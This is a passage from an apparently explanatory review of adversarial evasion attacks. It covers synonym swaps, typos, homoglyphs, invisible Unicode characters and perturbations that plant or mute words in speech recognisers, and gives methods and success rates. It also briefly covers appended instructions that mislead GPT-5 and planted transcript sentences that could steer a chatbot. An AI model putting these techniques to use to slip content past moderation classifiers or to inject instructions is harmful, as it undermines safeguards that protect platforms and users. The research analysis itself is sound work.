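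These rates also depend heavily on what the researchers accept as a synonym. TextFooler used a word-similarity threshold of 0.7, compared with HotFlip's 0.8, and could replace as many words as it needed. When Jin and colleagues removed the similarity check on whole sentences, the attack reduced BERT's accuracy on film-review sentences to 6.2% instead of 11.5% and needed fewer queries. But some replacements became absurd, such as "melrose mise" for "melrose place".

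### Broken tokens and changed meanings

The attacker's choice of typo hardly mattered against classifiers that used one shared entry for all unknown words. Gao and colleagues pointed out that there are about eight billion possible seven-letter strings, while a classifier's dictionary often holds no more than 50,000 words, so almost any typo produced an unknown word.

BERT's tokenizer splits unfamiliar words into pieces from its vocabulary. In Abad Rocamora and colleagues' tests on BERT, DeepWordBug never produced unknown tokens, and Charmer produced them on only one of five datasets. Both attacks still worked, so a wrong sequence of known pieces can evidently mislead a model too. TextBugger produced unknown tokens in 17% to 50% of the altered texts, partly because it used rare characters.

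Synonym swaps leave the tokens intact but can change the meaning. Jin and colleagues list some of their own failures, including one in which "shows" became "testify", so that a man "testify the ransom money". According to Abad Rocamora and colleagues, the TextGrad paper reports that 56.5% of the texts altered by its gradient-based word-replacement attack had changed meaning. When a review's meaning changes, the classifier's new label may well be correct, and counting it as a successful attack inflates the success rate. Testing whether people accept the altered sentences requires studies with readers.

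Character edits are less likely than synonym swaps to change a sentence's meaning, but they can still do so. In a sentence saying that articles "are not able to be searched", Charmer changed "not" to "Got", which removes the negation. An older attack in the same comparison changed "likes" to "lies". HotFlip guarded against changes like the second by allowing only swaps that produced a string outside the vocabulary.

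Automatic measures of fluency don't reliably show whether an edit preserves meaning either. Abad Rocamora and colleagues used the language model GPT-2 to calculate perplexity, which is higher for more surprising text. "This film is good" scored 137, "This film is bad" 237 and "This film is goodd" 1,045. Any perplexity limit low enough to reject the reversed meaning would also reject the harmless typo.

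Spell checkers catch many misspellings but few synonym swaps. Li and colleagues passed their altered texts through a Microsoft spelling service, which corrected less than 10% of the word replacements. Inserted spaces were the easiest edits to correct in film reviews, and deleted letters were the easiest in toxic comments. A checker can also make the wrong correction. After the Charmer attack changed "charming" to "ch rming", one corrector turned it into "cold running", which removed the praise.

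Whether altered texts also fool other classifiers probably depends more on when the attack stops editing than on whether it uses misspellings or synonyms. DeepWordBug, which misspells words, keeps editing until it reaches a set limit on edits, and its texts cut the accuracy of other word-reading networks from around 90% to between 20% and 50%. TextFooler, which swaps in synonyms, and TextBugger both stop as soon as the first model errs. Other classifiers still correctly labelled 75% to 90% of the film reviews that TextFooler had altered to fool one classifier. TextBugger relies mostly on misspellings, which break tokens for any model that reads words, yet it fooled other classifiers on only about 15% to 31% of full-length film reviews.

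### Large language models as classifiers

Anyone can now use a general-purpose language model as a classifier by asking it, for example, whether a review is positive. Charmer's tests included Llama 2-Chat, a seven-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2023. A faster version of Charmer made it misclassify 95.5% of the film-review extracts, with an average of 2.6 character edits. TextFooler succeeded on 85.8% and DeepWordBug on 50.8%. A general-purpose model of that size was therefore not a safe replacement for BERT, but the leading models of 2026 are far more capable.

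Larger models handle accidental typos much better. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) reviews earlier tests in which GPT-4 handled misspellings better than the other models tested and came close to human ability. *FLUKE* (2025) compared three sizes of Llama 3.1 on mathematical word problems. Spelling changes did measurable harm in 10% of cases for the 8-billion-parameter model and 2% for the 70-billion-parameter model. The 405-billion-parameter model did no better than the 70-billion one on spelling, and slightly worse when the punctuation changed. These tests measure a different skill from classification and, unlike Charmer, don't search for the most damaging typo.

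A model's size protects it less dependably when the attacker searches for changes that fool it. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) trained language models of many sizes to classify spam and film reviews. Their main attack adds ten tokens to the end of a text and improves them step by step. Like HotFlip, it uses the gradient to find promising replacements, but it then tests them on the model before choosing one.

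This attack fooled the smallest Pythia model, with 7.6 million parameters, almost every time on film reviews, and the largest, with nearly 12 billion, less than 20% of the time. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Larger models in the newer Qwen2.5 family were also somewhat harder to fool on film reviews, but not on spam. Giving the attacker more computing time steadily raised the success rate at every model size.

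Tokens added to the end of a message are easier to spot than a typo, so these results apply only loosely to misspellings. Howe and colleagues mention an earlier study in which larger models were somewhat more robust to word substitutions. Size also had an uneven effect in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026). Among three sizes of a model that scores the quality of answers, the middle one, with three billion parameters, was generally the most robust. Attacks that inserted whole sentences were more effective against larger models.

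Language models can also write the attacks. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) used language models to reword texts so that GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B misclassified them on four sensitive tasks. The reworded texts remained natural and close in meaning to the originals, and they also caused errors in models that had not been used to find the rewordings. This method requires no synonym list or hand-written misspelling rules.

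General-purpose models also follow instructions, which gives them a weakness that BERT doesn't have. In *Semantics as a Shield* (2025), GPT-5 classified the sentiment of 93.0% of the texts correctly, but only 47.5% when an attacker added an instruction to the end. The older GPT-4o fell only from 90.5% to 85.0%. A newer model can therefore be more accurate on clean text and still be easier to mislead. These results don't show how GPT-5 would handle a misspelling, because adding an instruction is a prompt attack rather than an evasion attack.

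The Llama 2 result is the clearest direct measurement of how attacker-chosen misspellings affect a general-purpose model. It doesn't show how well a Charmer-style search would work against the best models of 2026, especially through a service that returns only a label.

Smaller, specially trained classifiers remain fragile. *Beyond Surface Cues* (2026) tested a detector of machine-written Korean essays based on XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of BERT. The detector was very accurate on clean text but fell to near chance once typos affected more than about 3% of the machine-written text. The paper added no typos to the human-written essays, so the detector may have learned to treat clean spelling as a sign of a machine. A second detector, which measured broader linguistic features, did worse on the clean essays but declined more slowly, and it overtook the first at a typo rate of about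 4%.

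## Laboratory experiments with look-alike and invisible characters

Look-alike and invisible characters can disrupt a word's tokens as much as a misspelling does, but the reader sees little or no difference.

### Random look-alikes

*Text Processing Like Humans Do* introduced an early attack of this kind, VIPER, in 2019. Each character in a text has the same fixed probability of being replaced with one of up to 20 similar characters. An easy version only adds an accent to the letter. A harder version accepts any character whose official Unicode description names the same letter. This includes some poor likenesses, such as the Cyrillic и, which Unicode describes as a small letter i but looks like a backwards n. VIPER never queries the model, so it is as likely to alter a letter in "the" as a letter in an insult.

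Six people with native or near-native English tried to type out the original sentences. They got 75% of the sentences exactly right when accents were added, about the same as the 72.5% they got right when nothing was changed. Even when each character had an 80% chance of being replaced, they recovered at least 93% of the characters on average in every version of the test.

Software did much worse. When the harder version replaced 40% of the characters, three programs that label nouns, verbs and other parts of speech all fell below 60% of their normal scores. A toxic-comment classifier seemed to hold up best, losing 30% of its score only when VIPER replaced 90% of the characters, but that score can't fall very far. It measures how well the classifier ranks toxic comments above harmless ones, and random guessing scores 0.5.

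When VIPER replaced 10% of the characters in toxic comments, the toxicity rating fell for 24.1% of them. In 55% of those cases, VIPER had happened to alter a word from a list of 20 offensive ones. Altering a slur in one comment cut the classifier's combined rating for six kinds of toxicity from 3.29 to 0.11, while altering the word "he" in another made almost no difference. An attacker who chose the words deliberately would presumably need far fewer changes than VIPER.

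The easy and hard versions did almost equal damage to the models, although people found the accents much easier to read.

### Four edits to the encoding

Boucher and colleagues looked for edits that readers wouldn't notice. They settled on four, each using a legitimate feature of Unicode.

| Edit | What the reader sees | What the tokenizer receives |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible character | The same text | An extra character, which can split a word in two or become an unknown token |
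| Homoglyph | The same letter, or nearly the same | A different code point, which turns the word into a rare token, an unknown token or several pieces |
| Reordering marks | The same text in the usual order | The letters in a different order, with the marks among them |
| Deletion mark | The same text, if the software carries out the deletion | An extra letter followed by a backspace |

The effect of an invisible character is easiest to see in a translation model, because its mistakes are readable. Boucher and colleagues gave an English-to-French model the sentence "And I think about my father." When they added one zero-width character after the "a" in "about", the French output included the phrase "bout de course". The model had evidently received "a" and "bout", which is a French word for "end". In another version, a zero-width space split "father" into "fat" and "her", and the translation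 mentioned "masse adipeuse", or fatty tissue.

Invisible characters can be visible in some fonts. Font designers can choose to draw something for them, and many fonts show a box or question mark for a rare character they don't cover. Homoglyphs also depend on the font. Boucher and colleagues took their homoglyphs from lists of easily confused characters that the Unicode Consortium publishes to help software developers guard against them.

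Reordering marks exist because a document may mix English with Hebrew or Arabic, which run from right to left. In one example, Boucher and colleagues stored an account number as 4321 and put a mark in front of it that made the digits appear from right to left. The reader saw "Send money to account 1234", but the French translation gave the account as 4321. Swapping two neighbouring letters in the middle of a text takes ten marks.

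To make a deletion edit, the attacker inserts a letter and then a backspace. Inserting five letters, each followed by a backspace, lowered the toxicity score of "You are a coward and a fool." from 96.8% to 8.2%. Two of the five were inside "fool", so the classifier received a string that was no longer a word.

However, deletion is probably the least practical of the four edits. Copying text from a screen usually omits the deleted letters, so the attacker has to send the code points directly to the model. Boucher later wrote that deletion marks leave visible traces in most web browsers and that attackers would likely avoid them. The classifier fell from 96.8% to 8.2% on altered code points, but a comment typed into an ordinary website might not cause the same drop.

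### Searching for the best five edits

Unlike VIPER, Boucher and colleagues' attack searches for the most damaging edits. It is a black-box method called differential evolution. The search starts with 32 random candidates, each a list of numbers that says where the edits go and which characters they use. To improve a candidate, it picks three others, *a*, *b* and *c*, and calculates

$$p_{\text{new}} = p_a + F \times (p_b - p_c)$$

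where *F* is a constant between 0 and 2. It mixes some of the resulting numbers into the existing candidate, runs the model on the altered text, and keeps the new version if it works at least as well as the old one. Ten rounds with 32 candidates come to about 350 runs of the model per text. Boucher describes the results as a lower bound, since a longer search would probably find better edits.

The experiments allowed zero to five edits and covered five tasks: translating text, detecting toxic comments, recognising emotions, picking out names, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Five of the eight models were available to download, and the other three were commercial services.

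Homoglyphs, reorderings and deletions each weakened IBM's open toxicity classifier on 250 toxic sentences, by up to 75%. Invisible characters had no effect. Boucher and colleagues also tested Google's Perspective API, a service that websites use to screen comments, on 50 sentences. As the number of edits grew, it too classified fewer of the sentences as toxic.

In the sentiment test, the attack tried to make a classifier output each of six emotions in turn. It succeeded up to 79.2% of the time with five edits. But one of the six targets was always the emotion the classifier had already chosen, so a sixth of the attempts would have succeeded with no edits. If all of those counted as successes, the rate for the other five emotions was about 75%. The same correction lowers the best result on pairs of sentences, which have three possible labels, from 80.0% to about 70%. The 90.2% reported for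 picking out names is based on an even looser measure, which counted an attack as successful if a single token received the target label.

An attacker who saw only the final label did almost as well as one who saw probabilities (79.6% versus 80.0% on the sentence pairs), so a service would gain little protection by hiding its probabilities. With ten edits, all four methods misled the same model about as often as TextBugger and DeepWordBug, whose misspellings a reader can see.

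The two other commercial services were Google's and Microsoft's translators. Because each query cost money, Boucher and colleagues used only 20 sentences and three rounds of search, but the translations still got worse. Edits made for one company's service also worsened the other's translations, which is evidence of transfer. Outside the main experiments, a Google search for "The meaning of life" returned about 990 million results in 2021, and none once the phrase contained 250 invisible characters. Boucher and colleagues reported the problems to the companies, so the current services may behave differently.

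*Fact-Saboteurs* later used the same search against a BERT model that checks claims against evidence. Although the search had no information about grammar, it often edited names and main verbs, which carry much of what the model needs to match a claim with its evidence.

Other attackers first choose which words to alter. In *MMU NLP at CheckThat! 2024*, Roadhouse, Shardlow and Williams (2024) ranked words by importance, much as TextFooler does, and then tried up to 50 homoglyph versions of each important word until the label flipped. Against BERT classifiers, this changed 91% of decisions about COVID-19 misinformation, compared with 74% for TextFooler, which swaps in synonyms. On propaganda, homoglyphs changed only 47% of decisions and TextFooler 75%. The two methods were within a few points of each other on three other tasks. Homoglyphs are harder to see than synonym swaps but were not reliably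 more effective.

The same competition showed a flaw in how researchers measure such attacks. This attack placed fifth among the six teams' entries on an automatic score that combined success with similarity to the original, but human judges ranked it second for preserving meaning. Part of the automatic score came from a language model that compares two texts, and the homoglyphs presumably caused errors in that model too.

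### How damage grows with the number of edits

Most of the models in these experiments were designed in 2020 or earlier. In *Antares-Smaug*, Khan and P (2026) tested a newer one, Laya, which is built on ModernBERT, a 2024 successor to BERT. Laya reads a text, a question and a list of named options, and gives each option a probability. A company might use it to sort support tickets without anyone reading them. Khan and P applied fixed edits to 566 short texts and counted how many correct answers became wrong after each edit. Before the edits, the version of Laya in the table answered 87.1% of the questions correctly.

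| Edit | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|
| Zero-width space after every character | 72% |
| Full-width letters, meant for use beside Chinese or Japanese text | 71% |
| Cyrillic for every letter that has a look-alike | 57% |
| Soft hyphen (an optional, normally hidden hyphen) at a 30% rate | 41.0% |
| Zero-width space after 30% of characters | 36.5% |
| Cyrillic for 30% of letters | 19.7% |
| Accents added to letters | 12.4% |
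| Cyrillic for 10% of letters | 5.7% |
| One mark that reverses the text direction | 2.6% |

Full-width letters are noticeably wider than normal ones and accents are visible, so Khan and P overstate when they write that a reader can't see any of these edits. But the zero-width spaces at the top of the table are invisible in most fonts, and they did the most damage.

The damage closely followed the growth in the number of tokens. A common word such as "service" usually takes one token. Adding a zero-width space after each of its seven letters turns it into 14 characters that the tokenizer can no longer match to the word, and these may take more than 14 tokens. A single direction mark adds a little to the input but leaves every word whole. Ranking 16 kinds of edit by token growth gave nearly the same order as ranking them by lost answers, with a rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 means identical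 orders. Two other versions of Laya gave 0.95 and 0.93.

Breaking up the words seems to matter more than lengthening the input. Khan and P also added 300 words of harmless boilerplate after the texts, and only 16% of the correct answers were lost. Very heavy edits may do further harm by pushing part of a longer text out of Laya's 512-token window, so the model never receives it.

Token growth also explains why Cyrillic look-alikes did less harm than zero-width spaces or soft hyphens at the same rate, although Khan and P had predicted the opposite. A look-alike replaces a character, whereas the other two edits add one and also break the word.

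These results cover one family of models, tested on texts that a language model wrote and labelled. The edits were spread through the text without any search for the most damaging positions. An attacker could put them all in the words that matter most, so the 5.7% loss from 10% Cyrillic doesn't show that a few homoglyphs are harmless.

How quickly the damage builds up also depends on the task. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, Creanga and Dinu (2026) put homoglyphs into machine-written texts and tested whether a detector based on RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, still recognised the texts as machine-written. Without homoglyphs, it detected every text. Replacing 5% of the characters, or about 15 per text, made it miss 13% of the texts. It missed 32% when 10% of the characters were replaced and 40% at 15%. The share missed then levelled off, at 41% for both 20% and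 30% replacement.

Fooling the detector took many more changes than fooling Boucher and colleagues' classifiers, probably because it relied on evidence spread over the whole text. Creanga and Dinu searched for individual words to swap and found no useful swap in 49 of 50 texts. An insult often depends on one or two words, so an attacker can disguise it with a few edits. But signs of machine writing may lie in the overall choice of words, which a few edits barely change.

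The levelling off is harder to interpret because this detector also labelled 76.3% of human-written scientific abstracts as machine-written. It may have flagged some of the machine-written texts at 30% substitution because it tends to label formal prose that way, not because it could detect them despite the homoglyphs. The figures also come from a single detector and English texts, and in a separate test at the same threshold the attack succeeded 30% of the time, not 41%. The rise between 5% and 15% substitution is more informative than the exact height of the plateau.

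### What different tokenizers do

Invisible characters had no effect on three of the models that Boucher and colleagues attacked: IBM's toxicity classifier, the emotion classifier and the model that picks out names. The researchers suggested that the training data might have included such characters or, more likely, that the models' tokenizers discarded them. The emotion and name models were BERT and a smaller version of it, and BERT's standard tokenizer does discard zero-width characters before it splits text into words.

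RoBERTa's tokenizer keeps invisible characters because it builds its vocabulary from bytes and can therefore represent any character. A zero-width space takes three bytes in UTF-8 and can become up to three tokens. One RoBERTa model assigned a 99.8% probability to "I am beyond proud" contradicting "Oh, what a fool I feel!" Adding five zero-width spaces reduced that probability to 0.3%.

A tokenizer that can represent every character therefore does not by itself protect a classifier. Creanga and Dinu attribute their homoglyph results to a mixture of rare and unknown tokens, but RoBERTa's usual tokenizer should produce only the rare ones.

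*Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) compared how several tokenizers handle invisible characters, for use in marking documents rather than in evasion attacks. Only the tokenizer of t5-small, a small language model, ignored any of the characters, and it ignored six. The tokenizer of a related model, flan-t5-small, registered all of them but merged six with the preceding letter. Overall, about 22% of invisible characters added exactly one token, almost the same share as for emoji. An attacker who doesn't know the target's tokenizer can't be sure what a given invisible character will do, although most modern tokenizers will probably pass it on to the model in some form.

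Discarding invisible characters also does not protect against homoglyphs. The three models that zero-width characters did not affect still made mistakes when Boucher and colleagues used the other edits. A tokenizer can safely drop a character that carries no meaning in English, but to undo a homoglyph, software has to determine which letter the writer meant. Cleaning programs try to do this with lists of look-alikes.

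### Whether large language models recover the intended letters

Large language models often manage without such a list. In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025), researchers injected so many invisible characters that the tokenizer could split the text into single characters. Several large models kept part of their ability to answer, which the researchers found surprising. An edit that destroyed most of Laya's correct answers may therefore do less damage to a much larger model trained on far more text.

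In *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems*, Alexander, Juneja and colleagues (2026) tried to use homoglyphs to stop students from pasting their homework into ChatGPT and Gemini. Simple substitution failed, as both systems could solve a well-known problem about irrational numbers even after the researchers had altered so many of its characters, nearly all of them, that people found it hard to read.

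But the models seemed to rely on memorized textbook material as much as on the question itself. When the researchers deleted the word "rational" from "nonzero rational number", the models restored it without noting the change. Such repairs might help a moderator, but they misread the text when the writer means something unusual.

Alexander and colleagues used this by changing the problems slightly before adding homoglyphs. In a classic puzzle involving an 8-gallon jug, they replaced the 8 with a rare symbol that people read as a 6, and Gemini solved the puzzle for 8 gallons. In another problem, they replaced every 1 in a sum with a symbol resembling a 7. ChatGPT mistook the symbol for π and worked out the rest correctly. When they replaced only one of the 1s, ChatGPT treated the symbol as a display error and solved the original sum. Using more homoglyphs weakened the attack here because ChatGPT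 could detect the change from the repeated symbol.

With these methods the researchers eventually got wrong answers to all 69 questions in their main test. They needed about 1.5 attempts per question for ChatGPT and 1.7 for Gemini, and changed about three characters each time. These numbers make the attack look somewhat more effective than it is, because the researchers first asked the models about individual symbols and kept those the models failed to recognise, and they could keep trying until an answer was wrong.

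Answering homework questions is also a different task from classifying comments, but the results do suggest which texts are most at risk. A large model may well recover a familiar insult with two Cyrillic letters in it, because the insult has plenty of context and only one plausible reading. An account number, a price or an unfamiliar name provides much less context, so the model may replace the altered characters with whatever was most common in its training data.

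## Laboratory experiments with altered sound files

Researchers with full knowledge of a speech recogniser's weights learned to alter recordings so that it transcribed whole sentences nobody had spoken. But listeners could hear the first of these perturbations, and each worked for only one recording. Much of the later research tries to remove these limits.

### Planting a sentence in a recording

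Carlini and Wagner took 100 recordings from Common Voice, Mozilla's public collection of speech, and picked ten wrong sentences at random for each. They left out sentences that were too long for the recording, because DeepSpeech outputs at most one character per frame, or 50 a second.

The loss that guided the attack comes from connectionist temporal classification (CTC), the method that DeepSpeech's developers used to train the system. Suppose an attacker wants the word "no" from a clip of only three frames, for which the network gives these probabilities:

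| Frame | n | o | blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Five sequences become "no" once the decoder merges repeated letters and removes blanks: "n n o", "n o o", "n blank o", "blank n o" and "n o blank". To get the probability of a sequence, CTC multiplies its three entries, so "n blank o" has a probability of 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.168. It then adds up all five:

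$$P(\text{no}) = 0.126 + 0.126 + 0.168 + 0.063 + 0.036 = 0.519$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of this sum, −ln 0.519 ≈ 0.66, and it falls towards zero as the probability of "no" approaches 1. A full sentence has too many sequences to list, but a standard algorithm adds up their probabilities quickly.

The attack repeats a cycle up to 5,000 times. In each cycle, a program runs the recording through DeepSpeech, calculates the loss, and moves every sample slightly in the direction that lowers it, without exceeding the loudness limit. The program lowers the limit after each success. One recording took about an hour on a single graphics card, or a few minutes each when the researchers processed ten together.

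The attack succeeded for every pair of recording and sentence. On average, the perturbation peaked 31 decibels below the speech. A perturbation 30 decibels below the speech has about 3% of its amplitude:

$$10^{-30/20} \approx 0.032$$

The distortion ranged from −45 decibels, or about 0.6% of the speech's amplitude, to −15 decibels, or about 18%. It rose by roughly 0.1 decibels for each extra character in the chosen sentence.

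Using the CTC loss makes the perturbation louder than necessary. If the attacker wants "ABCD" and the network already outputs "ABCX", only the last letter needs to change, but the CTC loss also rewards making the A more likely. Carlini and Wagner therefore used a successful CTC attack to fix which character belonged to which frame, then switched to a loss that excludes each character once it is the most likely one in its frame. This lowered the average loudness of the perturbations from −31 to −38 decibels, but the quieter perturbations reliably worked only against DeepSpeech's quick decoder.

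The same method could make DeepSpeech transcribe classical music as sentences, with distortion averaging −20 decibels, or transcribe speech as silence. Encoding the maximum of 50 characters a second required distortion of −18 decibels. All of these attacks required access to the model's weights, and the researchers fed the altered files directly into DeepSpeech instead of playing them aloud.

A later repetition suggests that the success rate depends on the chosen sentence. In *Impact of Phonetics on Speaker Identity in Adversarial Voice Attack*, Dar, Yan and colleagues (2025) used the method on recordings of 109 speakers, with 16 target phrases. Their results include all 109 speakers for "yes" and "open the door", but only 47 for a 17-word sentence full of consonant clusters, presumably because the attack failed on the rest. The hardest sentences also needed much louder perturbations, at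 a signal-to-noise ratio of about 15 decibels instead of 40. These perturbations also interfered with speaker recognition software. With a 19-word target sentence, one system matched only 44% of the altered recordings to the right speaker.

### Hiding the perturbation under the speech

Limiting only the loudness of a perturbation does not hide it well, because it can still run at a similar level through the whole recording, including the pauses, where even a faint hiss is noticeable.

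Auditory masking can hide a perturbation more effectively, because a loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies harder to hear. For example, a 1,000-hertz tone at 60 decibels makes a much softer tone at 1,100 hertz inaudible, while an equally soft tone at 5,000 hertz may remain audible. MP3 compression uses this effect to discard parts of a recording that listeners would not hear. An attacker can instead place the perturbation in those parts.

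Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, used the hearing model from MP3 compression to attack Kaldi, a widely used open speech recognition toolkit. For each moment and frequency in the original recording, they calculated how loud an added sound could be before a listener would notice it. They then scaled every step of the attack so that most of the change fell where the speech would mask it.

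Schönherr and colleagues also adjusted the timing by picking the sequence of speech sounds that best fitted the original recording. A recogniser can reach the same sentence through many such sequences, because people talk at different speeds. In one test, this adjustment cut the word error rate from 64.3% to 36.4%. The rate compares the transcript with the attacker's sentence, so a lower rate means a more successful attack.

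The hearing thresholds turned out to be too strict to obey exactly, so the researchers let the perturbation exceed them by a set margin. These are the results for speech after 500 steps:

| Permitted excess over the thresholds | Word error rate against the attacker's sentence | Average measured excess |
|---|---|---|
| No thresholds used | 2.1% | 10.1 dB |
| 40 dB | 11.1% | 6.5 dB |
| 30 dB | 16.4% | 5.9 dB |
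| 20 dB | 36.4% | 5.5 dB |
| 10 dB | 92.7% | 4.7 dB |
| 0 dB | 138.2% | 3.1 dB |

When the perturbation was not allowed to exceed the hearing threshold, the attack mostly failed, and the word error rate passed 100% because Kaldi often added words from the original speech. With an allowed excess of 30 decibels, increasing the number of steps to 1,000 lowered the rate from 16.4% to 7.5%. With the best settings, the attack succeeded in up to 98% of cases and took less than two minutes for a ten-second file. Music hid the perturbation better than speech did.

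In listening tests, nobody could make out the planted sentences, and people understood the original words as well as they did in the unaltered recordings. This doesn't show that the altered recordings sounded normal, since a listener may notice noise without hearing any words in it.

Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, came closer to an inaudible attack. Their target was Lingvo, a Google system that generates a transcript piece by piece. They first found a small perturbation by Carlini and Wagner's method, then removed the loudness limit and penalized only the part of the perturbation that rose above the masking threshold:

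$$\text{audibility penalty} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\{p_\delta(k)-\theta_x(k),\,0\}$$

Here *p*<sub>δ</sub>(*k*) is the perturbation's level at frequency *k*, *θ*<sub>x</sub>(*k*) is the threshold below which the speech hides the perturbation, and *K* is the number of frequencies. Sound below the threshold adds nothing to the penalty, however much energy it contains. The program increased the penalty's weight when the attack was succeeding and reduced it when the attack was failing.

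All 1,000 attacks made Lingvo output exactly the chosen sentence, whereas it transcribed only 58.6% of the unaltered recordings without a mistake. The chosen sentences were about as long as the originals, which made the attacks easier.

Qin and colleagues then recruited 80 people online to listen through headphones. The study also tested new examples of Carlini and Wagner's attack:

| What listeners reported | Unaltered audio | Masked attack | Carlini and Wagner's attack |
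|---|---|---|---|
| Heard noise in a single clip | 19% | 23% | 66% |
| Picked the original as more natural than the altered clip | not applicable | 66% | 82% |
| Judged the clip identical to the original | 85% | 76% | 24% |

Most listeners noticed the perturbation that Carlini and Wagner had called nearly inaudible. When listeners heard only one clip, the difference between the masked attack and unaltered audio was not statistically significant. Given the original for comparison, they did better than the 50% expected from guessing, so the masked perturbation was very hard to hear but not inaudible. Neither this attack nor Carlini and Wagner's ever succeeded once the researchers added simulated room echoes.

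### One sound for any recording

All these attacks need the recording in advance, so they don't work on live speech. A universal perturbation is a single sound that the attacker prepares beforehand and can use on any speech. Early versions still had to cover the whole recording, but a much shorter sound was enough against Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022.

Unlike DeepSpeech, Whisper produces a transcript piece by piece, and each piece depends on the audio and the pieces before it. It stops when it produces an end-of-transcript marker. An attacker who can make it produce that marker first gets an empty transcript, whatever the person says.

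Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Muting Whisper*, trained a 0.64-second sound to do this. They placed it before each of 2,864 audiobook recordings and adjusted its 10,240 samples to maximize

$$\prod_{j} P(\text{end marker first} \mid \text{sound followed by recording } j)$$

The product covers all the training recordings, so a sound that fails badly on a few scores poorly. Raina and colleagues trained a separate sound for each of eight Whisper models, from the smallest, "tiny", to "medium". On new recordings from the same collection, the sounds silenced between 97.8% and 99.7% of transcripts. A random sound of the same length had no such effect. Training took about half an hour on one graphics processor for the tiny model and more than eight hours for medium.

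The sounds failed mostly on long recordings. On the medium model, the recordings that still produced text averaged 43 words without the added sound, compared with 17 for the rest. The sound cut that average to 25. The sounds also worked on at least 92% of recordings from TED talks, BBC broadcasts and a collection of volunteers' speech. They were less reliable when Whisper translated speech instead of transcribing it. For speech in French, German, Russian and Korean, the sound made for the tiny model silenced at least 94% of the translations into English, but the sound made for the medium model silenced between 10.5% and 50.7%.

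Raina and colleagues limited the sound to 2% of the largest amplitude a file can hold and expected it to resemble brief static. They described it as imperceptible but ran no listening test, so that claim remains unproven.

Liu, Innuganti and Yan (2026), in *GhostPrefix*, trained short opening sounds to produce more complicated outputs than silence on 13 open models, including Whisper and Wav2Vec 2.0, a Meta model that first learns from unlabelled speech. One attack aimed to add the sentence "Give me a wrong answer" before an otherwise normal transcript. The sentence appeared in 92% to 100% of transcripts, averaging 97.6%. Compared with the normal transcript, the rest of the text had a word error rate of about 8% on average, but as much as 21% on one Whisper model. Such a transcript could mislead a chatbot that takes instructions from it.

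To replace a whole transcript, Liu and colleagues made the model output a chosen sentence and then the end marker, so that it did not transcribe the speech that followed. They tested this only on eight models that produce text piece by piece. The transcript matched the chosen sentence exactly in 84% to nearly 100% of cases, depending on the model. The attack sounds lasted 1.75 to 3 seconds, longer than for the other attacks.

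Liu and colleagues first tried to make models produce nonsense by training the sound to lower the probability of the correct transcript. On Whisper's large-v3 model, this gave a word error rate of only 16%. They then trained the sound to push the model's internal representation of the audio as far as possible from its normal state, and the rate rose to 103%. Across all eight models, the rates ranged from about 100% to 181%.

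Shorter sounds also worked less often. In tests of the planted opening sentence, a one-second sound worked on 93% of recordings for one large Whisper model, while a half-second sound worked on only 8%. A quarter-second sound almost never worked on any of the four models tested.

These sounds are audible, so Liu and colleagues tried to disguise them. They based the versions they later played through a loudspeaker on a phone notification or a car horn, and kept the altered sound close to the original. Twenty listeners who did not know about the attack rated the altered sounds between 2.4 and 2.9 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 4.1 for real everyday sounds. On a scale where 3 meant "moderately unusual", the altered sounds scored 2.8 to 3.4 and the real ones 1.7. People might ignore one such noise in a busy room, but the ratings don't support calling it unnoticeable.

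### Rebuilding speech and predicting it

An attacker can also change the speech itself instead of adding a sound to it. The attack in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* converts a recording into features, lists of numbers that describe its speech sounds and voice. It alters the features by up to 10% of their overall size, then uses a vocoder, a program that generates speech from such features, to produce a new recording of the same sentence.

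The researchers tuned the features in 50 steps to make Whisper-small mistranscribe English audiobooks, which took about ten seconds per recording. The word error rate rose from 4.8% to 75.4%. To check whether the rebuilding alone could cause the errors, they left out the part of the loss that attacks Whisper, and the rate was 6.6%. On Chinese speech, the attack raised the share of wrong characters from 6.3% to 72.3%.

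Ten volunteers compared original and altered clips and heard no difference in 86% of the pairs. Qin and colleagues got a similar figure, 85%, when they played people the same file twice, but the studies used different listeners and recordings, and ten volunteers is a small group. When the volunteers listened to altered clips alone, they found no marked distortion in 92%. They typed out the altered speech with a word error rate of 5.5%, so the words remained clear.

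This attack still needs the complete recording. In *Hearing the Unspoken*, Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) tried to attack live speech by using a language model to predict the missing words. Their program transcribes the first one to four seconds of a sentence, and Llama 3 predicts how it will continue. A separate network then uses the sound and the text to generate a three-second perturbation.

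An attack on Wav2Vec 2.0 at a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels raised the word error rate from 2% to as much as 35.6%. A version of the attack without any text raised it to 15.2% under the same conditions, and plain white noise had almost no effect.

The best case assumes that the program runs instantly, but in practice it took about 0.6 seconds. With a delay of half a second or one second, the rates fell to between 11% and 21%. Averaged over the eight delayed settings, the full attack reached about 18% and the version without text about 16%, so most of the language model's advantage disappeared.

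It is also unclear whether the predictions themselves help. When Xie and colleagues replaced the predicted words with a transcript of what the speaker said next, the attack usually got weaker. The network may benefit from having some text, whether or not that text is right. The study didn't test whether listeners could hear the perturbation. At a tenth of the speech's amplitude, it could well be audible, since most people noticed Carlini and Wagner's, which was usually much quieter.

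### Fooling an unseen model

For an attacker who has the weights, dictating a sentence is now routine in the laboratory. Without them, spoiling a transcript is much easier than choosing its words. The following tests measured transfer from one model to another:

| Attack and aim | Built on | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered features, any errors | Whisper-small | Whisper-large | 53.0% word error rate |
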